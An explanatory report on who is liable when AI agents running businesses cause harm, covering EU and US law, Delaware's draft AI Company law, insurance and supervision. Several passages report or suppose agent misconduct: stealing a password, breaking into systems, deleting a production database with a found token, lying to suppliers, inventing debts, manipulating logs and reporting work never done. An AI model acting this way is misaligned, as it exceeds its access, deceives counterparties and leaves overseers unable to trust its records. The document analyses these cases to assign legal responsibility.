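The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of private data can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume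 either one once the claimant has shown it is likely. A manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude this liability toward an injured person.

The directive would help a guest burned in Paris, but not a customer whose sign was late, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It may also create a new risk for Northside, which can be liable as the importer if it imports the signs from a workshop outside the EU.

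### Whose intent counts

Most serious crimes require intent, but contract claims and many consumer-protection claims don't. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt* explains that a prosecutor generally has to prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and that it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI.

Suppose Northside's agent finds a workshop employee's password in a public file and uses it to read the workshop's wholesale prices. The workshop can bring a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it lost at least $5,000, but the Act prohibits *intentional* access without authorization, and the operator knew nothing about the break-in. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned senators in September that the hacking laws are poorly suited to holding people liable for what agents do. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the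 appeals court treated the user as the one accessing the site, but that doesn't establish what the user intended.

If an employee had stolen the prices to help Northside, a US court could generally attribute the employee's intent to the company. No established rule lets a court do the same with an agent, even if its log contains a plan to steal the password. A company might therefore be harder to convict if an agent committed the theft than if an employee did.

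Prosecutors could focus on what the operator knew. As with false invoices, an operator who learns about the access and lets it continue has a weaker defense. Courts can also treat a person as knowing something if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. An operator who gets three complaints and deletes the logs unread would risk being treated as knowing about the access.

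A developer may know that its models sometimes break into systems and still be unaware of a particular break-in. The speakers at the October panel warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer just because its agent did something unlawful, although Keith notes that some laws require only recklessness.

A pending lawsuit may clarify civil liability for what agents do. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law after OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. Because OpenAI both developed and operated those agents, the case may reveal little about how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator.

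### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how the law can apply to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He says one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

US employment discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley v. Workday proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers that used its software. Mobley, the plaintiff, alleged that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The judge reasoned that employers had handed over part of their traditional role in hiring. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed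 the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

The "agent" in this case is Workday, the company, so the decision is compatible with the view that a program is only a tool. If a business platform's software screened applicants for a job at a subscriber's shop, as Luna did at Andon Market, the platform could be in a similar position, and both it and the shop might face a claim.

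The wedding customers would get little help from *Mobley*. It depends on laws that specifically mention an employer's agents, and the customers can enforce an ordinary contract to buy a sign only against the seller. They might have a claim against the platform if its checkout named the platform as the seller.

### The Northside case, party by party

| Claim | What the defendant could owe | What the claimant must prove |
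| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer against operator | $260 | An order, payment, late delivery and the cost of a replacement |
| Workshop against operator | $5,000 | The order, and that it binds the operator through authority, ratification or use of the agent as a tool |
| Customer against platform | Probably nothing for late delivery | That the platform was the seller, or owed a duty that covers financial loss |
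| Customer against developer | Probably nothing for late delivery | A duty that covers financial loss, and that a fault in the model caused it |
| Burned guest against operator | Medical costs and other damages | That Northside sold a defective sign and the defect caused the burn |
| Burned guest against developer | A share of those damages, if anything | A defect or carelessness in the AI, and a link to the burn |
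| FTC against operator | Refunds and possibly penalties | No reasonable basis for the three-week promise |
| Prosecutor against operator | A fine or prison | Intent to defraud the customers |

The customers and the workshop owe each other nothing, since they have no contract and the workshop never promised three weeks. Northside could try to recover its losses from the platform or the developer, but whether it succeeds depends mostly on its contracts with them.

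### Terms that make the customer "solely responsible"

Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Naïve's terms have a similar effect because they cap what the operator can recover and require the operator to cover certain claims against the platform.

After using the remaining sales money, Northside needs another $12,800 to pay the customers and the workshop. If its platform charged $50 a month and capped liability at a year's fees, Northside could recover at most $600 from the platform and would have to find the other $12,200 itself, even if a fault in the platform's software had hidden the workshop's ten-week quote.

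If the burned guest won damages from the developer, the developer's terms might let it recover the money from Northside. But if Northside had no money, the developer would bear the cost.

An operator should check whether the terms cover the model's actions or only mistakes in its answers, and whether the liability cap applies when the provider ignored a known fault. A large customer may be able to negotiate these points, but a subscriber paying $50 a month probably can't and should assume the provider will pay for almost nothing.

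### Who ought to pay

One view is that the operator should pay for the harm an agent causes, because the operator chose the goal and gave the agent access. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence should be held responsible. His example is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database.

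In that example, a court could reasonably ask whether PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic should each have prevented the deletion. PocketOS, the operator, had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Cursor supplied the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also rejects the idea that agents act on their own. In September 2026 he said he would resist describing them as actors that "break loose", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails from recent incidents had shown agents carrying out their instructions.

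News reports disagree about whom Ferguson would hold liable. The Straits Times reports that he meant the developers who instruct agents, while Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, says he meant human operators. The difference hardly mattered in the OpenAI incidents, where one company was both developer and operator. For Northside, his reasoning suggests that the operator would be liable. But the operator told the agent to grow the business and didn't tell it to promise signs it couldn't deliver, so "the tool did what it was told" doesn't fully describe what happened.

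FTC Chairman Ferguson doesn't want new legislation yet. In April he told a Senate committee that the FTC shouldn't become the general regulator of AI (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). In 2024 he opposed the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought developers shouldn't be penalized for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the settlement in 2025. It is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents' behavior, so Ferguson seems more willing to pursue developers when their own agents have caused the harm.

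Others want developers to share the cost, because only developers can change the model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, predicts that developers would train agents more carefully if they had to pay for the damage, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Operators also can't watch everything their agents do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

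Vending-Bench gives this view some support. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers there and GPT-6 Astra didn't, although both had the same goal, so no operator's decision explains the difference.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that making developers liable is like making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in its car. It also warns that heavy liability would slow US companies in their competition with China. The comparison works well when an operator tells an agent to steal, but less well for Northside, where the agent, unlike a car, made its own choices.

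It would be sensible to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented. Northside's operator could have stopped the sign sales with a simple rule against adding products, so the developer's share should be small or zero. If a model regularly invents debts even when its instructions forbid it, the developer should pay more. It is hard to prove in court which case applies, since the developer holds the test results and the platform may hold the logs.

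Some harm may cost more than either party can pay. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that act, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Such a scheme could suit a rare disaster caused by an agent, but it is less suited to small and possibly common losses such as undelivered wedding signs.

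Anyone setting up a fund for small claims would need to know how common they are. If 10,000 operators each paid $50 a year, the fund would have $500,000, enough for about 39 shortfalls the size of Northside's. It would run out if more than one business in 256 left a shortfall that large each year. Careful operators would also pay for careless ones unless the fund charged by risk.

Another proposal is to put the agent's business in a separate company that holds money for claims. Delaware's draft bill for companies managed by AI agents includes part of this idea. A claimant would know whom to sue, but would be compensated only if the company had enough money or insurance.

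### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill deals only with hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would make operators and developers liable, not the agents themselves, despite the headline.

The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

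If the operator's test covers an agent that acts "recklessly", a court would have to decide what recklessness means for a program. Hawley has instead described the test as covering users who deploy agents recklessly. His version is easier to apply because a court can ask what the user knew and which limits the user set.

The bill could cover Northside's agent when it used the stolen password, but it would not cover the late signs, the overheating sign or a false invoice.

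Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. RedState thought a proposal made so late in the session was unlikely to succeed. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which he introduced in July. The full name of Warner's bill refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

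Broader proposals would matter more to a business like Northside. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would make developers liable for several kinds of harm, including financial loss, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). An operator who substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product would count as a developer. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, and these could include some "solely responsible" clauses.

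Under the same draft, a developer and an operator who both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay the whole amount. Suppose a court orders $15,600 for the wedding customers and finds the developer 10% at fault. The developer's share would be $1,560, but if Northside could pay only $7,800, the customers could collect the other $7,800 from the developer.

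### What insurance covers

Northside's business insurance may not cover everything the agent does. A standard US general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage and certain advertising offences, so it would normally pay the burned guest's claim but wouldn't pay for the late signs.

That may not be true if the policy excludes AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies that covers almost any use of AI. Under an exclusion, Northside's insurer could argue that the burn arose from AI because an agent chose the sign. Northside could answer that bad wiring caused the burn, but it might have to argue that in court while also defending against the guest's claim.

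A few companies sell insurance for AI. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer first has to establish how well the tool normally performs, which for a chatbot might be the share of questions it answers correctly. This is much harder for an agent whose business changes from month to month, for example from selling posters to selling neon signs.

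The price of insurance depends on how often agents cause losses, and the public evidence on that is poor. If one business in 20 had a $12,800 shortfall each year, the insurer would need $640 a year per business just to pay claims, which is more than a year's subscription at $50 a month. If the rate were one in 200, it would need $64. An insurer that doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth will probably base its price on the higher one or restrict the cover.

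Before launch, the operator should tell the insurer in writing that an AI agent will choose products, write to customers and spend money. An insurer may be able to cancel a policy if the policyholder hid an important fact. The operator should then ask the insurer to state in writing how the policy would treat a late delivery, an injury from a product the agent chose, and a break-in by the agent into a computer system.

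## Putting the business in its own company

Northside's customers and its workshop had claims of $20,600, and the business had $7,800 left. The operator would have to pay the other $12,800 personally if they ran the shop in their own name, but usually not if they owned it through a company. Delaware is considering a new kind of company for businesses that an AI agent manages. It would protect the owner in return for duties that the owner of an ordinary company doesn't have.

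### What a limited liability company does

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common form for small US businesses. The owner, called a member, files a short document with a state and puts in some money. The company then owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Under the liability shield, the member doesn't personally owe those debts and normally risks only what they put in.

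If Northside were an LLC, its creditors would share the $7,800 and get about 38 cents on the dollar. A wedding customer with a $260 claim would receive about $98, and the workshop about $1,890 of its $5,000. The total loss would be the same as before, but the customers and the workshop would bear $12,800 of it.

Limited liability can also make a bad business worth launching for its operator. A business with an even chance of making $10,000 or losing $20,000 loses $5,000 on average. If the operator puts $5,000 into an LLC and the creditors bear the rest of any loss, the operator gains an average of $2,500 and the creditors lose an average of $7,500. An agent could launch a company like this every week, compared with perhaps one a year for a person. An operator who had to put in $20,000 would bear the whole loss and have no reason to launch, which is the main argument for requiring a minimum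 amount of capital.

Limited liability doesn't protect one part of a company from another. If an operator lets an agent sell neon signs through the same LLC as a $200,000 printing business, the sign business puts the printing business at risk too. Forming a second LLC for the agent's business costs a few hundred dollars and keeps their liabilities separate.

### When the owner still has to pay

The operator can still be personally liable for some of the business's debts. If the operator personally guarantees the company's credit card, as banks often require for a new business, the operator owes whatever the agent charges to it. An operator who accepted a platform's terms before forming the company may also owe the platform personally. The agent should use the company's full name in every order, because a supplier who couldn't have known that a company was buying may be able to hold the operator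 to the contract.

Operators also remain liable for their own carelessness, so the guest burned by Northside's sign could still sue the operator personally for negligence.

Courts can also set the shield aside, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The tests differ between states, but a creditor usually has to prove that the owner and the company weren't separate in practice, and that keeping the shield would lead to fraud or injustice. Courts ask whether the owner mixed personal and company money, kept proper records, took money out when the company couldn't pay its debts, and gave it enough capital for its business. They rarely set the shield aside only because the company had too little capital.

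An agent can create this kind of evidence without the operator noticing. If it has access to both the operator's personal card and the company's card, it may buy adverts with whichever one works. The operator should therefore give it access only to company accounts.

### Companies that nobody owns

US law may already allow an LLC with no owner. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a founder could make one in four steps. The founder first creates an LLC with themselves as the only member. They then adopt an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, that requires the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides. Next, they transfer the program's equipment and any rights over the program to the LLC. Finally, they resign as a member.

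The LLC could then own property and make contracts at the program's direction. The program needn't be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a simple broker for cloud computing. But the program needs some way to get a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects to the last step, arguing that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left. His argument has some support in many state laws, which dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern replies with a two-LLC variant. The founder makes each LLC a member of the other and then leaves both, so each still has a member but no person is a member of either. Corporation law generally stops shares held in this circular way from voting, but most LLC laws have no such rule. Bayern adds that the method needs to work in only one state, because other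 states normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

The variant is a good answer to the objection that an LLC must have members, but Bayern accepts that a state could still sue to dissolve such a company.

Law professor Lynn LoPucki thinks ownerless companies would be extremely dangerous. Bayern quotes his warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of the argument. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. Bayern puts off discussing the dangers and points out that legislatures can repeal the statutes his method relies on.

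An article on Technical.ly is more optimistic. It argues that an AI-run LLC would have to obey the law like any other, that courts could order it to pay damages or stop what it was doing, and that it would have a reason to comply because business partners demand insurance. This is plausible for a company that has assets and wants to keep trading, but much less so for one that has already moved its money, because a court cannot jail a program for defying its orders.

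Most operators have little use for an ownerless company, since it can't pay profits to an owner. Suppliers and customers have more reason to care about such a company, because nobody has to put in more money if the company runs out.

### Delaware's draft bill and who could use it

Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI under eased regulations (DeRobertis, *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*). The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a type of company that an AI agent manages and a single member owns.

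AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary program in which businesses test something new under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Under § 8005, an applicant must describe the risks, prove that it and the AIC have enough capital, and plan how to wind the business down. It must also swear that it can shut the agent off. It can ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but under § 8006 the agency that enforces a rule can refuse. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State then decides on the application, and the applicant can't appeal.

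The sandbox would last 30 months, and § 8007 gives each company 24 months to finish its test. A company that registered in month 20 would have at most ten months before the sandbox ended. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that organizations would have 30 months to apply, but the draft lets the committee close applications earlier.

The draft also excludes individuals on both sides of a deal. The definitions in § 81-102 would allow an individual member, but § 8005 accepts applications only from entities organized in Delaware, such as LLCs and corporations. A person would therefore have to form an ordinary company first and have that company own the AIC, although the headline of TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* refers to a business that needs only a single human.

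Under § 8007, the AIC may test its business only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities. Northside could use an AIC to buy signs from the workshop, but not to sell them to couples planning a wedding. This rules out most of the online shops that business platforms advertise. An agent that sells software or design work to other companies would still qualify.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the liability shield applies, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, and when the test will end. These disclosures help a supplier decide whether to ask for payment in advance, but they don't help someone who never deals with the company, such as a guest at a hotel that bought one of its signs.

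### One member and an agent as manager

Section 81-401 allows an AIC exactly one member, and § 81-201 bars one AIC from owning another. Under § 81-601, an AIC with no member must dissolve. Neither of Bayern's methods works for an AIC under these rules, but the rules don't change the law on ordinary LLCs.

The agent manages the company under § 81-301. If the company loses its agent, the member has to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. An operator would therefore need to be ready to take over at short notice, for example if the developer withdrew the model.

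Section 81-103 deals with what the agent knew and intended, which courts have no settled way to decide. Both the agent and the company are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. In the Northside case, the workshop's ten-week quote was in the agent's records, so an AIC would be presumed to know that its promise of three weeks was false. It might also be presumed to know that a sign's power supply would overheat if the agent could have worked this out, even if the agent never did the calculation.

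The draft also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could foresee. If the agent used a stolen password, the company couldn't avoid a claim just by arguing that software has no intentions. The company could probably still rebut the presumption with evidence, as is normally allowed, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The presumptions don't apply to the member, and a state law can't change what a federal prosecutor has to prove.

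The agent must also document every action in a signed record. For comparison, the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial each averaged about 1,300 tool calls a day. If each call counted as an action, a person spending one minute on each record would need more than 21 hours to read one agent's records for a day.

State Representative Krista Griffith, who helped develop the draft, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). The June text doesn't require this. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, says the AI would check each activity against encoded limits before acting, which isn't in the June text either. Both safeguards resemble a commercial product described in The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence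 Company* and made by Norm Ai, the company working with Delaware on the plan. Griffith and Fasken may be describing a later draft, or how Norm Ai expects the system to work.

Without independent review, the accuracy of the records would depend on the agent that writes them. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence, citing recent security incidents in which agents manipulated logs. HurumoAI's agents reported work that never happened, so a signed record could also be false.

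### The five-part capital test

The member's protection depends heavily on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". Under § 81-102, it must be able to continue in business, have sufficient capital for what it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, and its cash and similar holdings must at least equal that minimum. The liabilities include contingent ones, which the company may have to pay, such as those from a pending lawsuit.

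The Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft gives no figure, so the table uses an assumed minimum of $50,000. It applies the last two tests to a company with $120,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash.

| | At the start | After a contingent claim of $35,000 | After buying $15,000 of stock instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Liabilities | $40,000 | $75,000 | $40,000 |
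| Liabilities plus minimum | $90,000 | $125,000 | $90,000 |
| Asset test | Met | Failed | Met |
| Cash | $60,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Cash test | Met | Met | Failed |

The company is inadequately capitalized if it fails any of the five tests. After the $35,000 claim, the member would need to add slightly more than $5,000.

The result depends on how the company values the $35,000 claim. If it has a 20% chance of losing, it might count only $7,000 and pass easily. A creditor would argue for the full amount. For payments to the member, § 81-407 allows any reasonable accounting method, but the draft has no similar rule for deciding whether the shield applies.

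The stock purchase may be the greater practical problem. An agent could make a sensible $15,000 order, well within its authority, and immediately weaken the member's protection. An operator could prevent this by having the bank refuse any payment that would leave less than, say, $55,000 in the account. The cash test also excludes money in a restricted account, so deposits the company holds for customers might not count.

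### The member's shield and its exceptions

Under § 81-303, only the AIC owes its debts, and the member isn't liable for them merely because it is the member. The section also adds protection that ordinary LLC law doesn't spell out. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of an act, a claimant can't hold the member liable for that act solely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent.

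*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by Norm Ai's chief executive and Delaware's Secretary of State, says that the shield doesn't apply when the member fails to capitalize the company. That simplifies the draft, under which a claimant against an undercapitalized AIC could use the two arguments but would still have to win one of them. It probably wouldn't be hard to argue that the company was an instrument of the member that chose its agent and goal.

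Even in a well-funded AIC, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law". In the draft, the second exception includes breaches of civil law and covers a person who *should have known* that the law prohibited the conduct. A member that used an AIC to send unrequested invoices could therefore be liable even if it had never looked up the rules. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes this exception more narrowly, as deliberate crime.

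Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's list leaves out another exception, which covers business outside the company's stated purpose. The member also stays liable for its own conduct under § 81-302, so a claimant could still accuse the member of choosing or supervising the agent carelessly.

Under the June draft, a supplier could rely on an agent's apparent authority as it does now, because § 81-301 makes the agent a legal agent of the AIC and § 81-105 leaves ordinary law to fill the gaps. The Innovation Attorney claims that an agent's contract would bind the company only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had authority, but the draft contains no such rule.

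### Why the agent couldn't change the business by itself

An AIC must file a statement of purpose that describes its business in reasonable detail, and under § 81-204 it has power to act only within that statement. The member can amend the statement under § 81-202 by signing and filing a certificate, but the company's operating agreement can't vary it under § 81-205.

For example, an AIC's stated purpose might be to sell printed posters to offices. On Monday its agent starts offering neon signs to hotels. On Friday the member reads a sales report that lists the signs and does nothing. From then on, the member has knowingly allowed business outside the statement of purpose and is liable under § 81-303, however much capital the company has. The member might be liable from Monday if a sensible owner would have set up an alert. The draft doesn't make clear whether the member would owe only the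 losses from the signs or all the company's debts, though a court would probably prefer the narrower result.

The member might also need new permission from the state. Section 8005 requires a separate application for each innovation a company wants to test, and § 8009 lets the state suspend a test that goes beyond the approved application. A few new poster designs would hardly require a new application, but a move from posters to electrical goods might.

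The bill therefore suits an agent that runs a business someone has already chosen. An agent that searches for its own business could propose neon signs, but the member would have to approve the change and file it. The operator should require a person to sign that filing. Section 81-111 lets an agent sign on the member's behalf and doesn't expressly exclude an AI agent. An operator who gave the software general authority to sign documents might therefore lose this check.

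### Two million dollars of harm

Suppose the AIC in the first column of the table sells software maintenance to other businesses. Its agent deletes several clients' databases and causes $2 million of damage. The AIC was adequately capitalized at the time, the work was within its purpose, and the member did nothing wrong. The AIC owes $2.04 million and has $120,000. Whether its creditors can collect the rest from the member depends on how a court reads two parts of the draft together.

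The first reading protects the member. Section 81-303 provides that the member isn't liable for the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and it requires the company's capital to be assessed as of the time of the act. If later harm could remove this protection, the member would lose it when they needed it. Under this reading, the creditors would share $120,000 and recover about 6 cents on the dollar.

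The second reading starts with § 81-402, which requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized." After the damage, the company needs more than $2.09 million in assets to pass the asset test, so the member must contribute just over $1.97 million. Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the company for that sum and lets a creditor enforce the duty on the company's behalf. The creditors would then be paid in full. On this reading, the member owes the money because it broke its own duty to contribute, not merely because it is the member.

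The member could try to avoid liability by dissolving the company the day after the accident. Under § 81-604, claims against a dissolved AIC reach only its undistributed assets and whatever the member received after dissolution, which supports the first reading. But the creditors could argue that the member already owed the company $1.97 million when it dissolved the company, and that the company's right to collect that debt is itself an asset.

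The first reading better fits the bill's purpose. Its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield was the incentive to take part, and compared the AIC with any LLC. The second better fits the wording of the contribution duty, since creditors need that duty most when a company can't pay. A court could choose either, so a member can't be sure that its loss is limited. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection.

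The legislature could settle this with a one-sentence amendment that either limits the duty to restoring the $50,000 minimum or excludes claims for harm done while the company was adequately capitalized. Either change would help the member but leave the clients with most of a $2 million loss, unless the state also required insurance.

Even the second reading might not help the clients much, because the member must itself be a company. If the member is an LLC with $200,000 and no other debts, the creditors would share $320,000 and recover about 16 cents on the dollar. To reach the person behind the LLC, they would need to pierce its veil or prove that the person was careless. An applicant must prove it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to keep that capital afterward. A client with a lot at stake should therefore ask for proof of insurance or a guarantee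 from a company that could pay.

### Would the bill make anyone more accountable?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving autonomous software a legal identity would provide injured people with a clear party to sue. The company would have capital, a registration number and a record of its conduct, and the state could shut it down. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that nobody is currently clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

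The claim that nobody is accountable is too strong. In a case like Northside's, customers can already sue the operator, or the operator's company if it has one. It is harder to hold someone accountable for an anonymous agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, but a person who set one up to avoid the law is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes Delaware's attorney general.

The bill's supporters also warn that autonomous businesses will otherwise move offshore. This argument is weak when applied to most operators, who can already let an agent run an ordinary US LLC. Nay himself argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops them.

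Law professor David Hoffman similarly objects that the proposal is "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY. He also worries that it would outsource liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that he predicts "an overly generous liability shield" with no convincing policy reason behind it, according to TechRadar.

In most respects, the AIC protects its owner less than an ordinary LLC does. An LLC's owner usually has no minimum capital to maintain, no open-ended duty to add more, and no liability just because the company tried a new product. Baker's criticism is strongest against the rule that bars claims based on agency or instrumentality. A person harmed by an ordinary LLC's agent can argue that the agent was really working for the owner, but with an adequately capitalized AIC, that argument alone would fail.

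Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the state is trying to shield anyone from liability and says it aims to define who is liable. Zeberkiewicz's account of the incentive is hard to reconcile with that denial. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. The example of the business that loses $5,000 on average supports his claim if the minimum capital is low. A high minimum would reduce the problem but also keep small operators out.

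Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the damage AI-run companies might cause. The draft answers some practical questions. Under § 8009, for example, the member must fulfil any continuing duties after the test ends or find someone else to do so. But it leaves important choices to the committee, including which businesses are too dangerous to admit. The AIC chapter allows any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz answered "fair enough" and said he didn't think a company would do it.

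Fasken also reports the objection that software doesn't fear losing a job, a reputation or money, as people in business do. This matters most when an AIC's member is a thinly funded company whose owner takes no part in the business. Requiring a named person to approve the riskiest actions would restore some personal accountability, but the June draft doesn't require this.

Supporters see a controlled trial as better than waiting. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs the University of Delaware's center for corporate governance, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies, given how many businesses form there. Callahan compared the plan to a fire code, which nobody would scrap just because a fire got through a wall. A trial could produce better evidence than exists now, but § 8011 keeps companies' records out of public view, and the committee needn't publish any results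 until its final report. Outsiders might therefore learn little before legislators decide whether to make the form permanent.

### Money, Congress and other states

Delaware has a financial interest in the answer. Taxes and fees from more than two million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new company form would hugely benefit those revenues. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 20,000 of them would add only 1% to them. The trial would raise almost nothing, and the state would earn significant revenue only if the form became permanent and popular.

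The Next Web points out that the official who would run the program promoted it with the founder of Norm Ai, a company helping to build it. Norm Ai sells AI compliance software and could gain customers if the state required such systems. Delaware Public Media found that Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. The possible market is a better reason for scrutiny than this small payment.

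On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer that the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, he also raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to keep out its competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer suggested the letter was political, since it came just before an election, and said he would wait a few days.

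The bill had not reached the governor or the legislature by the end of October because the wider AI Commission still had questions about it. On 30 November, Fasken described it as awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027. An operator deciding now can't form an AIC, and may face different rules if AICs become available.

No other US state has announced an equivalent, according to Fasken, but Texas and Nevada have been competing with Delaware for companies and could copy the idea to earn fees. Wyoming came close in 2021, when it let smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, manage an LLC. Utah, by contrast, barred its government bodies in 2024 from recognizing AI as a legal person. That law might not apply to an AIC, because an AIC is a company that an AI manages.

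The Innovation Attorney asks whether a court outside Delaware would honor an AIC's liability shield if the AIC had harmed a local resident. Section 81-104 applies Delaware law to the member's liability, and courts usually respect such a rule for ordinary companies. They may be less willing to respect it for a company with no human manager, especially if the injured person never agreed to deal with the company.

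Congress could also override the states. Although Burns objects to the bill, he told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law is what could end Delaware's business of registering companies.

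## Supervising the agent and stopping it

A separate company can limit the operator's losses, but it doesn't prevent the agent from causing harm. To prevent harm, the operator has to decide which actions need a person's approval, check what the agent is really doing, and be able to stop it.

### Choosing approval points

To decide which actions only a person may authorize, the operator can ask of each kind of action whether the business can undo it, how much it could cost, whether it affects anyone outside the business, and whether it starts a new kind of business.

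A workable rule is that a person must approve an action if it starts a new kind of business, could cost more than a set amount, or affects an outsider in a way the business can't undo. The agent can do everything else alone. The cost should include everything the action commits the business to, so a tool at $30 a month on a one-year contract counts as $360.

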